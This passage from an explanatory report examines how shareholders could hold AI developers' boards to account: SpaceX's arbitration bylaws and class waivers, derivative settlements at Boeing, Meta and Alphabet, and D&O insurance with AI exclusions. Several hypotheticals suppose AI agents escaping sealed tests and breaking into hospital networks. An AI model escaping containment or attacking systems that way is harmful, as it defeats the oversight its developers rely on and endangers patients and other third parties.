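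Manesh has proposed a new theory that a charter is a contract among three parties: the company, its shareholders and the state that created the company. On this theory, if Delaware has not agreed to arbitration, there is no arbitration agreement for federal law to enforce. Corporate law gives the theory some support, because a Delaware charter can contain only what the state permits, and the state already forbids many terms that two private people could agree on. Section 115 also treats arbitrators and out-of-state courts alike, so Delaware could argue that it is protecting its own courts rather than targeting arbitration.

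However, the Supreme Court has been unreceptive to novel limits on arbitration. In 2017 it struck down a Kentucky rule that an agent needed explicit permission to sign away a client's right to go to court. No court has ruled on Manesh's theory, so a Delaware company that adopted an arbitration clause today would bear the cost of litigating it.

### A claimant's path through SpaceX's bylaws

SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Its new bylaws took effect on June 15, 2026, the day its offering closed, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026). They cover claims against the company, its directors and officers, the banks that sold the shares, and Elon Musk as controlling shareholder.

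Suppose that agents built by xAI break into a hospital network. Suppose also that SpaceX's directors had ignored warnings, that the company's offering document said its tests were secure, and that an executive repeated this in an interview months later. Shareholders could then have three claims.

| Claim | First stop | Who decides it | Can shareholders sue as a class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight claim over the ignored warnings | Texas Business Court | A judge, without a jury | Not applicable; one holder or group of holders with 3% sues for the company |
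| Section 11 claim over the offering document | Texas Business Court | A judge, without a jury | No |
| Rule 10b-5 claim over the interview | Texas Business Court | Arbitrators, after the court rules that it has no power to hear the claim | No |

Federal law gives federal courts sole power over Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024, would have to turn the third claim away. The shareholder must nevertheless go through these steps:

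1. File the claim in the Business Court's Houston division.
2. Wait for a ruling that the court lacks jurisdiction, and for that ruling to become final and unappealable. That could take about a month if nobody appeals, and much longer if SpaceX does.
3. Request arbitration from ICC. One arbitrator hears a claim of up to $5 million. For a larger claim, each side picks one arbitrator and those two choose a third.
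4. Argue the case in Houston under the federal pleading rules of 1995. A stenographer records the hearing, and the arbitrators issue a decision with findings of fact and law.
5. Defend or challenge the award in court, which the bylaws tell to review it as it would a Texas judgment.

Deminor reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticized SpaceX for describing the jurisdiction question as "unsettled" although the statute answers it. The first filing therefore takes time and money even though everyone can predict the result. Manesh suggests that SpaceX included this step because a bylaw that sent fraud claims straight to arbitration would plainly be a compulsory arbitration clause, whereas SpaceX's version looks like an ordinary choice of court.

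The bylaws don't fully match ICC's current rules. They cite Article 30 for the fast track, but since June 1 that article has covered early dismissal of hopeless claims, and the fast track is in Article 32. This is probably harmless because the bylaws allow for updates. Article 32 also gives the fast-track rules priority over anything contrary in the parties' agreement, which could override the bylaw providing for three arbitrators in large cases.

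The promised appeal is even less certain. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties cannot agree to broader court review of an award than the Federal Arbitration Act provides. Texas law allows it, which is why SpaceX chose the Texas Arbitration Act. But a dispute over a Rule 10b-5 award would probably end up in federal court, and Bloomberg Government calls it an open question which act a federal judge would apply. If the judge applied the federal act, neither side would get the broader review.

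#### The two class waivers

SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions in the Business Court and in arbitration. Shareholders cannot combine their claims, although the company can ask to combine them.

Class waivers in arbitration agreements are hard to defeat. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced one against a restaurant that could recover at most $38,549 and would have needed an expert study costing several hundred thousand dollars to prove its case. The Court reasoned that the law guarantees a right to pursue a claim, but not that pursuing it will be worth the money.

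The waiver has no such support in court. The Securities Act voids any term that makes a buyer waive compliance with the act, and a shareholder could also argue that the waiver is unconscionable or against public policy. Judges have read the federal protection narrowly. In 2025 a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Securities Act suit against the electric-vehicle maker Rivian, whose charter required such claims to go to federal court. A&O Shearman's *California Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2025) reports the court's view that the act does not protect a buyer's choice of court. But Rivian's shareholders could still sue together in federal court, while SpaceX's could not sue together anywhere. The few courts that have considered a class waiver separate from an arbitration agreement have disagreed with each other.

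### Challenges since the listing

Jarvis (2026), in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, reports that lawyers think someone will certainly contest the framework in court. As of autumn 2026, it had faced no significant judicial test, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Manesh thinks the first test may be a Section 11 claim, because it would stay in the Business Court and force a judge to rule on the weaker of the two class waivers. SpaceX's shares have fallen from their early high, but a Section 11 claim requires a price below $135, the price at which the company sold them.

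Few companies have adopted terms like SpaceX's. Zion Oil & Gas, which had also moved to Texas, adopted an arbitration bylaw for securities claims in December 2025, before SpaceX did, and Manesh knew of no other listed company that had adopted similar terms after the SEC's change. Boards may be waiting for a ruling, or may not want to anger large investors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that Kyle Seeley, the head of stewardship at New York State's pension fund, said in June 2026 that staying out of Texas would address many of the fund's concerns about the offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

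Anthropic stayed in Delaware, so its charter and bylaws cannot keep oversight claims out of the state's courts. It is unconfirmed whether they contain a forum clause, an arbitration clause or a class waiver for securities claims, and Delaware law does not settle the point. Many Delaware companies, including Rivian, require Section 11 claims to be brought in federal court, which still allows class actions. An investor considering a suit over Anthropic's offering should read both documents before choosing a court.

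### What a $10,000 claim costs

ICC charges a non-refundable filing fee of $5,000, according to its *Costs and Payment*, and arbitrators' pay is extra. For an investor who lost $10,000 on SpaceX shares because of a false statement about safety tests, the filing fee alone would equal half the loss.

SpaceX's bylaws reduce this burden. The company pays the ICC's fees and the arbitrators as long as there are no more than three similar claims within three years. Once there are more, each shareholder pays half of these costs, and SpaceX refunds that half only to those who win on every claim. Suppose one arbitrator costs $15,000, the ICC's fee brings the total to $20,000, and a lawyer and a financial expert cost $60,000.

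| | Typical class settlement | Arbitration, up to three similar claims | Arbitration, more than three similar claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's share of arbitration fees | None | None | $10,000 |
| Lawyer and expert | Paid from the settlement | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result if the investor wins or settles | Gains about $405 | Loses $50,000 | Loses $50,000, after the refund |
| Result if the investor loses | No cost | Loses $60,000 | Loses $70,000 |

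The class figure assumes that the investor recovers 5.4% of a $10,000 loss, the median settlement in the first half of 2026 as a share of estimated losses. That is $540, or $405 after deducting the 25% that the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation gives as the typical lawyers' fee. This is a poor return, and the Committee complains that many small investors never bother to collect. But no one would rationally arbitrate this claim alone, even if the arbitrators were free and victory were certain. If the arbitrators found the claim frivolous, the investor could also have to pay SpaceX's legal bills.

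A pension fund that lost $20 million, by contrast, could spend $2 million on lawyers and still come out far ahead, and it might recover a much larger share of its loss than it would from a class settlement. The waivers therefore mainly take claims away from small shareholders and from funds whose losses are too small to justify their own case.

### Thousands of claims at once

Lawyers have used individual arbitration against the companies that require it by signing up thousands of clients and filing all their claims together. A company that has promised to pay the fees then owes millions before anyone hears a case. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash, which had resisted paying more than $9 million in filing fees, to arbitrate with about 5,000 of its couriers one by one.

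If 5,000 SpaceX investors each lost $10,000, their losses would total $50 million. Under a clause that made the company pay all arbitration costs, the ICC's filing fees alone would be $25 million. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation calls this kind of pressure extortion, and suggests that companies pay for only a few test cases. Later claimants would pay their own costs and be reimbursed if they won.

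SpaceX's bylaws follow a similar plan. All similar claims must wait until the first is finally resolved, including any court review. The company and the remaining shareholders must then negotiate in good faith, and nobody can proceed until at least 90 days after the first claim ends. On the assumptions above, if all 5,000 then went ahead, the investors would have to put up $50 million in fees, and so would SpaceX. That is twice the amount in dispute, so both sides would have a strong reason to settle on the basis of the first result.

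The result of that first case would bind only the investor who brought it. A class settlement ends the claims of everyone who does not opt out, but SpaceX could win the test case and still face the other 4,999 claims. Waiting for the first result would also be risky for investors. Filing a class action pauses the two-year deadline for every member of the class, but an investor bound by SpaceX's bylaws would probably have to file a separate claim before the deadline.

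### What arbitration would do for safety oversight

Arbitration poses little threat to oversight claims. Delaware keeps them in its own courts, and SpaceX sends them to a public court in Texas, where the minimum stake required to sue is a much bigger obstacle. Arbitration matters for claims about what a developer told investors, which are often the only practical way for a small shareholder to test the developer's statements about safety.

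The most attractive benefit of arbitration is that experts can decide the case. Someone who has run containment tests could more easily judge whether a model passed one. But SpaceX's bylaws do not require arbitrators to have any technical knowledge, and the hardest questions in a fraud case are usually what executives knew and how much of the fall in the share price the falsehood caused. In court, expert witnesses can explain the technical questions to a judge.

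Secrecy is sometimes legitimate, because evidence about how agents escaped from a test could help others attack the same weakness, and engineers may speak more freely in private. But judges can already seal such documents one at a time while publishing their reasons. Arbitration keeps the whole case secret, including a finding that would warn customers, regulators or other developers' boards that a common safety method does not work.

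The most serious drawback of arbitration is the loss of precedent. Directors know that they need a safety committee and regular reports because judges published opinions about Blue Bell and Boeing. The pension funds told SpaceX, in a letter that Deminor quotes, that arbitration "keeps corporate law from developing through public court decisions". This concern is especially strong for AI, where judges have decided almost nothing yet. Most securities class actions also end without a finding on who was right, but judges publish rulings on motions to dismiss along the way, and companies learn from those rulings which statements about safety they can be held to.

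Lipton's objection is about fairness. SpaceX chose the system and may appear in it many times, while each shareholder probably appears once, so arbitrators who want future work have a reason to favour the company. The bylaws reduce that danger in claims above $5 million by letting the shareholder pick one of the three arbitrators. Requiring arbitrators to give reasons, together with court review, would also expose an obviously biased award, but shareholders with smaller claims would have less protection.

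The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that public enforcement would still deter fraud, citing the SEC's 583 enforcement actions and $8.2 billion in penalties and repayments in the 2024 fiscal year. Those totals depend heavily on who runs the SEC. If the agency enforced less, individual arbitrations at these prices could not make up the difference.

### Designs that would keep some of the benefits

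Arbitration awards can be made public. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers, publishes the awards in disputes between brokers and their customers, and its rules keep class actions out of arbitration so that customers can still join them in court. An AI developer could adopt both practices. The ICC's 2019 guidance allowed it to publish awards two years after the decision, but either party could object. SpaceX's bylaws do not promise publication, but they do not forbid a shareholder who wins from releasing the award, unless the arbitrators order otherwise.

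In 2009 Delaware began letting sitting Chancery judges arbitrate large business disputes in private. An open-government group sued, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that the public had a right to attend because the proceedings were in substance civil trials before state judges. Delaware never restored the private hearings.

SpaceX could also make the test-case system fairer by agreeing to be bound by any finding against it in the first case. Later claimants would then have to prove only their own losses, which would cut the cost of a $10,000 claim from tens of thousands of dollars to an amount a small investor might afford. A company confident in its safety statements would risk little by offering this. A developer could add a duty to send the state attorney general a copy of any award about a safety incident, with the exploitable details removed, and neither term would need a change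 in the law.

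## Settling, and making the board change

Oversight claims mostly stay in public courts, but judges rarely decide them. The first to reach trial was a suit over privacy at Facebook, now Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The trial opened in July 2025, 29 years after the *Caremark* ruling, and the parties settled the next morning, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. Boeing's directors had settled within two months of losing their motion to dismiss.

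### Why both sides settle

Directors whose motion to dismiss fails face a long and intrusive case. Meta's shareholders obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). Directors who lose at trial may have to pay damages themselves, but their insurers usually pay if they settle.

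Shareholders have their own reasons to settle, which Joel Friedlander, who represented the pension funds that sued Boeing's directors, explained to the judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). He thought it would be very hard to prove that the directors had acted in bad faith before the first 737 MAX crash. The claim that they responded badly to that crash was stronger, but it applied only to the harm that grounding the aircraft sooner would have prevented, which was far less than the $20 billion or more that Boeing lost overall. The directors' insurance came to $550 million, more than the most likely defendants could have paid themselves. About half of it also covered Boeing, so a settlement with other investors could have used up that half.

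Boeing's board could also have taken control of the case. Delaware lets a board appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors, who investigate the claim and can ask the court to dismiss it. Friedlander had no doubt that Boeing would appoint one if talks failed. The case would then have been paused for a long time while legal costs used up some of the insurance money, and the committee might have settled for less money without asking for the same reforms.

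### From negotiation to release

A mediator usually runs the talks. Layn Phillips, a retired federal judge, mediated the Boeing, Meta and Alphabet cases. When the sides are close but stuck, a mediator can make a mediator's proposal, which each side must accept or reject without changes. In the Meta case, four all-day sessions failed before both sides accepted such a proposal on the second day of the trial.

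The Boeing talks dealt with money and reforms separately. Every insurer had to agree to each change in the settlement amount, while Boeing's staff and lawyers negotiated reforms with the pension funds. The funds knew that insurance limited the amount, so they made company-wide reforms a priority. They also refused to pause the lawsuit during the talks.

After the parties sign, the company notifies its shareholders. The *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Alphabet to file the notice with the SEC, post it on its website and publish a summary in a financial newspaper. Shareholders can object, but they cannot opt out, because the claim belongs to the company. Few respond. Boeing had 587 million shares, and one investor sent lawyers to the hearing to object.

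The judge then weighs what the company gains against the claims it gives up. The shareholders who sued and the directors now both want approval, so the judge may be the only person in the courtroom with a reason to doubt the deal.

If the judge approves, the money goes to the company after the shareholders' lawyers' fees and expenses are deducted. Verus, a claims-administration firm, reports in *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* that those lawyers received about $53.6 million in fees and $4.4 million for expenses, which would leave Meta with about $132 million of the $190 million. The judge also dismisses the case permanently. In return for the money and reforms, the directors get a release, which stops the company, and any shareholder acting for it, from suing them again over the same facts, even on claims that nobody has discovered yet.

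### Boeing, Meta and Alphabet compared

| | Boeing | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged failure | Neglecting aircraft safety | Letting the company break a federal privacy order | Ignoring warnings about antitrust violations |
| First suit filed | 2019 | April 25, 2018 | December 3, 2021 |
| Motion to dismiss | Judge refused it for the directors on September 7, 2021 | Judge refused most of it on May 10, 2023 | No ruling; the case was on hold from April 2022 |
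| Settlement agreement | November 5, 2021 | November 20, 2025, after a deal in principle on July 17 | May 30, 2025, after the parties agreed terms in March |
| Final approval | March 2022 | April 2026 | September 30, 2025 |
| Sum | $237.5 million | $190 million | At least $500 million over up to ten years |
| Who pays whom | Directors' insurers pay Boeing | Directors' insurers pay Meta | Alphabet spends the money on its own compliance |
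| Main governance terms | Ombudsperson for five years; a new director with relevant expertise; independent chair | Privacy complaints go to a board committee every quarter; Zuckerberg no longer rules on directors' conflicts of interest | New Risk and Compliance Committee of the board; a council of senior executives that meets quarterly |

Alphabet promised to spend the $500 million itself, so although it looks like the largest sum, no director or insurer pays it, and it does not compensate the company for past losses. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in an *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the $500 million was a total, not an addition to existing plans, and asked how much the company had already planned to spend.

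Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, answered at a hearing in July 2025 that one compliance project had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, that project alone would reach $500 million in less than seven years. Lin compared the promise to guaranteeing her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting $20, according to the court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). She gave preliminary approval because of the new board committee, which Feldman said had been a bigger fight than the money, and had the transcript posted online so that shareholders could read the exchange.

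The cash settlements were large for oversight claims but small compared with the damage. Boeing's insurers paid 43% of the available cover, but that payment was only a little over 1% of a $20 billion loss. Meta's settlement was less than 4% of the $5 billion it had paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, over privacy.

### Whether the reforms work

Boeing's experience is discouraging. The company agreed to appoint an ombudsperson, a neutral official employees could take safety concerns to, and to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Less than two years after the judge approved the settlement, the door plug blew off. In February 2024 a panel of experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported a disconnect between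 Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation, a fear the ombudsperson was supposed to reduce.

It is hard to say how much the settlement helped or hurt. Mondaq notes that Boeing's reforms also came from agreements with the Justice Department and the FAA and from the company's own initiatives. The board had created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, before the settlement. An extra director probably would not have caught the missing bolts. Any accidents the reforms prevented would not appear in the record.

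The board's reports and meetings helped the directors win dismissal of the door-plug suit in August 2026, so the first group of shareholders arguably helped to build the defence against the next group's suit. The reforms can fairly be criticised for giving the board more information without requiring stronger action when a problem persisted, as the false stamping did.

Two older studies examined many suits. In *The Shareholder Suit* (1991), Roberta Romano studied a sample of more than 500 public companies and judged many of the governance changes won in settlements to be cosmetic. Ferris, Jandik and colleagues found in *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism* (2007) that boards tended to have a larger share of outside directors after a derivative suit. Neither study measured whether products became safer. A company in trouble may also change its board for reasons unrelated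 to the suit.

Companies seem to keep promises that can be measured. In an earlier derivative settlement, Google committed to spend $310 million over ten years from 2020, and Feldman told Lin that it had spent nearly all of it in five. Promises about behaviour are harder to keep. Facebook accepted the FTC's privacy order in 2012, and seven years later paid the $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken that order. The FTC could at least investigate and demand a penalty, but after a derivative settlement nobody has that job unless the agreement assigns it.

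### Terms that would suit an AI developer

Settlement terms should address the failure that shareholders alleged. Lin noticed that shareholders had accused Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings, while the settlement mainly ensured that warnings would reach them. The shareholders' lawyer replied that many other problems had never reached the board. At OpenAI, if reports of escaped agents never got past the security team, a better reporting line would help. If directors read the reports and did nothing, the company would need different directors or a rule that forced them to decide how to respond.

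| Term | Precedent | How a breach would come to light | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that reviews internal tests as well as releases | Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee | Shareholders inspect the minutes | Court orders the board to hold the reviews |
| Director with expertise in AI safety | Boeing's additional director | The list of directors is public | Court sets a deadline for filling the seat |
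| Direct line from safety staff to the committee | Boeing's ombudsperson | Staff complain, or the ombudsperson does | Court order; an employee may also sue over retaliation |
| Outside audit | FTC's 2019 order, which required an independent assessor for Facebook's privacy programme | The auditor's report is late or missing | Court orders a new audit |
| Public safety report | FirstEnergy's 2022 settlement, which required fuller disclosure of its lobbying | Anyone can see that it is late | Court order; investors may sue if it is false |

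A promise to create a safety committee would add little at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both already have one. A useful agreement would specify what the committee must receive, such as a report within 24 hours whenever a model reaches the internet from a sealed test. At OpenAI, the Foundation would also have to sign, since a suit on behalf of OpenAI Group would not bind the Foundation's committee.

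A settlement term about directors raises a similar difficulty. Boeing had to ensure that at least three directors had relevant expertise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. Anthropic could promise to nominate an expert, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the founders would have to agree to vote for that person. The agreement should also define expertise narrowly, because someone who has tested whether AI agents can escape would probably add more than an executive who has managed a software company.

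Of the settlement terms, the ombudsperson's direct line to the board is the one outsiders would find hardest to see being broken. Boeing's ombudsperson reported to an executive, the chief aerospace safety officer. But the agreement quoted by Ombuds Blog (2021) also required a private meeting with the board's safety committee at least once a year, and let the ombudsperson go to the committee at any time if managers were not dealing with a problem. An AI developer could add that only the committee may dismiss the ombudsperson.

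Six companies promised the White House outside audits, and a settlement term could make such audits binding on a developer. The public report could summarise the auditor's findings and leave out details that would help attackers.

None of these terms would have dealt with a problem like Boeing's stamping violations. For that, an agreement could require the directors to vote on whether to stop the work, and to record their reasons, if the same serious problem appears in two consecutive reports. They could still choose to continue, but a shareholder could later read who had voted for it and why.

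#### Keeping the promises in force

Lin's court kept the power to enforce the Alphabet settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), and the Delaware court kept the same power over the Boeing settlement. A party that discovers a breach can ask the judge to order compliance, and the judge can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys.

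The company can also change some terms lawfully. Alphabet's directors may modify their new committee if they decide in good faith, with advice from outside lawyers, that it is contrary to the company's interests. They must record their reasons, keep the change narrow and give the shareholders' lawyers 30 days' notice. This clause does not cover the $500 million, whose value the judge doubted, so the board has more freedom to alter the committee, which she valued. Some flexibility is justified because directors cannot promise to follow a rule that later harms the company, and a testing rule written in 2026 could be useless by 2028. But a judge could insist on approving any change that weakens safety.

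Most of Alphabet's terms last at least four years. The agreement requires a progress update to the board's own committee within 18 months of final approval. An AI developer could also send the court a yearly update, signed by a named director, so the shareholders' lawyers would not have to discover a breach themselves.

### What a settlement leaves undecided

The directors denied wrongdoing in all three agreements. After more than seven years of litigation, no judge has decided whether Meta's directors breached their duties, or whether they overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg, as the shareholders alleged. Other boards would have learned from a verdict how much proof of bad faith is enough. But earlier rulings stand after a settlement. Zurn's 2021 opinion still guides boards, although the Boeing case never reached trial. Meta's directors could also have won at trial, and the company would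 then have received nothing.

Settlements can also hide evidence. The amount of Meta's settlement stayed sealed from July until November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). The shareholders' lawyers in the Alphabet case must return or destroy the company's internal documents within 60 days of the settlement taking effect. In a suit over escaped agents, such documents might include the best account of who ignored the warnings. Settlement terms do become public before approval, so that shareholders can object to them. The parties could also file an account of the failure that leaves out exploitable details.

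### When a release goes too far

A release is reasonable in principle, since no insurer would pay $200 million if another shareholder could then sue over the same facts. Boeing's release, set out in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022), covered oversight of aircraft safety during the period in the complaint, which left shareholders free to sue over the later door-plug accident. It also did not cover the securities class action that investors were already pursuing.

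A broader release could block a stronger suit later. Suppose the first shareholder to sue OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face attack has only news reports, and settles for a new safety policy. A pension fund later obtains minutes proving that directors read the June alert and did nothing. The release would probably bar its suit. The fund could have objected before the judge approved the settlement, but it had no evidence then. To prevent this, the release should name the incident and the dates it covers and exclude later conduct, as Alphabet's does. The shareholder's lawyers should also have to show the judge which board records they obtained before settling. Directors will pay less for a narrower release, but in a safety case the lower payment is probably worth accepting.

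### Cheap reforms

Reforms cost a company little, and lawyers can use them to justify a fee. Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) includes, under its whistleblower programme, a description of a hotline that already existed. Lin thought that government investigations, not the suit, had probably led Alphabet to make many of its listed changes. Feldman replied that if companies got no credit for early reforms, shareholders' lawyers would tell them to wait until a settlement. His point has some force in a safety case, where a developer should not postpone a repair for the sake of a negotiation.

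Judges can respond by cutting the fee. Alphabet had agreed not to oppose a request for up to $80 million, but Lin awarded $37 million, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Zurn awarded $18.26 million in the Boeing case.

Who the shareholder is also matters. New York State's pension fund, which held nearly 1.2 million Boeing shares, had nine full-time specialists in corporate governance, and several of them helped draft the reforms. A fund that expects to own the company for decades has a stronger interest in reforms that work than a lawyer whose fee depends on closing the case does.

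## What a case costs and which insurance pays

Shareholders' lawyers usually work unpaid until a derivative suit settles, while directors' lawyers bill throughout. In the Meta case, the shareholders' lawyers received fees equal to about 28% of the settlement. Companies rarely publish their defence costs, but the 1.7 million documents that Meta's shareholders obtained allow a rough estimate. At 50 documents an hour and $300 an hour, reviewing them would take 34,000 hours and cost $10.2 million, excluding the cost of questioning witnesses. Software that sorts the documents first would reduce that figure, but the company must also review the documents it withholds.

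### Who pays the directors' lawyers

Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), lets a company pay a director's legal bills as they arrive, which lawyers call advancement. A serving director must promise to repay the money if it turns out that the company had no right to cover the bills. AIG's *Legal and Practical Limits on Indemnification and Advancement in Delaware Corporate Entities* notes that the statute does not require companies to advance anything. Most large companies promise to do so anyway, in their bylaws or in a contract with each director.

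That promise binds a board even if it comes to believe the accusations. If the company stops paying, the director can ask the Court of Chancery for a quick order. The company cannot cancel a promise in its charter or bylaws after the disputed conduct took place, unless the promise already allowed it.

When the case ends, the company must cover the legal expenses of a director who won, even on a technicality. Otherwise, what it may cover depends on whose claim it was. If investors sued over their own losses, the company may pay the director's legal fees, damages and settlement, provided that the director acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it may pay only the legal expenses, and it needs the court's permission to pay those if the court finds the director liable to the company.

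Delaware does not let a company reimburse its directors for a derivative settlement, because the settlement is paid to the company. If directors paid $200 million and the company reimbursed them, it would have recovered nothing and would still owe the shareholders' lawyers their fee. But Section 145 lets a company buy insurance for its directors against liabilities that it could not cover itself.

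### The three sides of the insurance

A directors' and officers' (D&O) policy has up to three parts. The company normally pays a fixed amount, called the retention, before the insurers pay anything.

| Part | Whom the insurers pay | Typical use at an AI developer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | Directors and officers whom the company cannot or will not cover | Settling an oversight claim; any claim after the company goes bankrupt | Usually none |
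| Side B | The company, for what it spent covering them | Legal fees in an oversight claim | Yes |
| Side C | The company, for claims against itself; at listed companies usually only securities claims | Settling a suit over false statements about safety | Yes |

All three parts usually share one limit, which legal fees reduce. A securities class action over the same incident could therefore use up the money that directors need for a derivative settlement. Newell, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, recommends an extra Side A policy whose limit the company cannot use. Lawyers call it "difference in conditions" cover because it can also pay when the insurers beneath it refuse to, and Newell says it generally costs less than cover with all three parts.

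A merger can also leave a gap in cover. D&O insurers pay for claims made during the policy period, whenever the misconduct took place. After a merger, the old company's directors rely on "tail" cover for earlier conduct, and the buyer's new policy covers later conduct. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) describes claims that fall between the two because they allege misconduct on both sides of the merger date. SpaceX's purchase of xAI could produce such a claim if investors alleged that the same safety warnings went unanswered before and after the deal.

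### When directors have committed fraud

D&O policies exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and illegal personal profit. In most policies, these exclusions apply only after the lawsuit against the director ends in a final ruling that can no longer be appealed. Under these policies, an insurer cannot refuse to pay because the evidence looks bad, or start a separate case to prove the fraud. A settlement produces no final ruling, so directors with damaging emails have a strong reason to settle before a verdict.

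The Delaware Supreme Court applied this strictly in *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021). After a trial, a judge had found that two leaders of the food company Dole committed fraud when its chief executive took it private. Because they settled before final judgment, one of their insurers still had to pay. The court also held that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud.

Whether insurance would cover a final verdict on an oversight claim is harder to say, because bad faith is not always fraud. Many exclusions would apply if a court found that directors knowingly let the company break a safety law. They would apply less clearly if it found that the directors had never tried to set up a reporting system, so insurers might have to pay.

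### An invented example

Suppose that agents from an AI developer damage a hospital network and a shareholder sues the company's ten directors for ignoring warnings. The defence costs $30 million, and the case settles for $200 million. All the figures in this example are invented. The company has a $10 million retention and bought its insurance in three layers:

1. The first $50 million, which the company and the directors share.
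2. The next $100 million, which they also share.
3. A further $100 million of Side A cover, for individuals only.

The company advances the $30 million in legal fees. It bears the first $10 million, and the first layer of insurance repays the other $20 million. The remaining $30 million of that layer goes towards the settlement, followed by the whole second layer and $70 million from the third.

The table also shows what would happen if the policies excluded claims related to AI.

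| Who pays | Full cover | AI exclusion in the two shared layers | AI exclusion in all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| Second layer | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Side A layer | $70 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Company | $10 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Each of ten directors | $0 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $230 million | $230 million | $230 million |

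The middle column assumes that the Side A policy pays when the insurers beneath it do not. With full cover, the company receives $200 million. If the shareholders' lawyers take 25% of that, the company gains $140 million after the fee and the retention.

The outcome in the last column would almost never happen, because few outside directors have $20 million to pay. The shareholders' lawyers would find out what the directors could afford and settle for that. If each of the ten could raise $3 million, the settlement would be $30 million, and most of the cost of the exclusion would fall on the company the suit was meant to compensate.

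### How insurers word AI exclusions

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include D&O cover. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* adds that it extends to what a company tells investors about AI and how it assesses the threats AI poses. The exclusion might affect one suit in ten at a bank, but at Anthropic or OpenAI it would remove cover for nearly every claim that anyone could bring against the board.

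Most insurers have not gone that far in D&O policies. Their exclusions are spreading mainly in general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, released three generative-AI exclusions for those policies in January 2026 (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions with regulators in 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. But insurers can choose whether to use an approved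 exclusion, and few had added theirs to policies by November.

Observers of the D&O market disagree about whether AI exclusions will spread. Lawrence Fine of the broker WTW told Davis, in *AI oversight creates fresh governance pressure for directors and officers*, that broad exclusions had not become widespread, and that one insurer had considered one for private companies and then backed away. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes major insurers as seeking approval for absolute exclusions in D&O policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, from December 2026, predicts that the exclusions will reach D&O cover soon. Fine's account is better evidence of the cover directors have today, because he was describing the policies companies buy rather than the forms insurers have filed.

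#### Carve-backs

A carve-back is an exception to an exclusion that restores some of the cover. If insurers try to exclude AI, Fine expects listed companies to insist on a carve-back for securities claims, because those claims are the main reason they buy D&O insurance.

Directors' cover for an oversight claim can depend on how the policy defines a securities claim. Many definitions include derivative suits, and a carve-back with that wording would restore the cover in the last column of the table to what it is in the first. A definition limited to breaches of securities laws would restore cover for a suit over a false statement in an offering document, but not for one over ignoring a safety warning.

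#### Older exclusions

Bloomberg Law points out that ordinary exclusions may be a greater danger for now. D&O policies normally exclude bodily injury, because other insurance covers it. PLUS (2026), an association of liability underwriters, explains that much depends on whether the exclusion applies to claims "for" an injury or claims "arising from" one. Suppose a patient dies after AI agents disable a hospital's systems. If the exclusion uses "for", the insurer can refuse to pay the family's claim but must still cover the shareholders' suit against the board. If it uses "arising from", the insurer can argue that the shareholders' suit also arose from the death and is therefore excluded.

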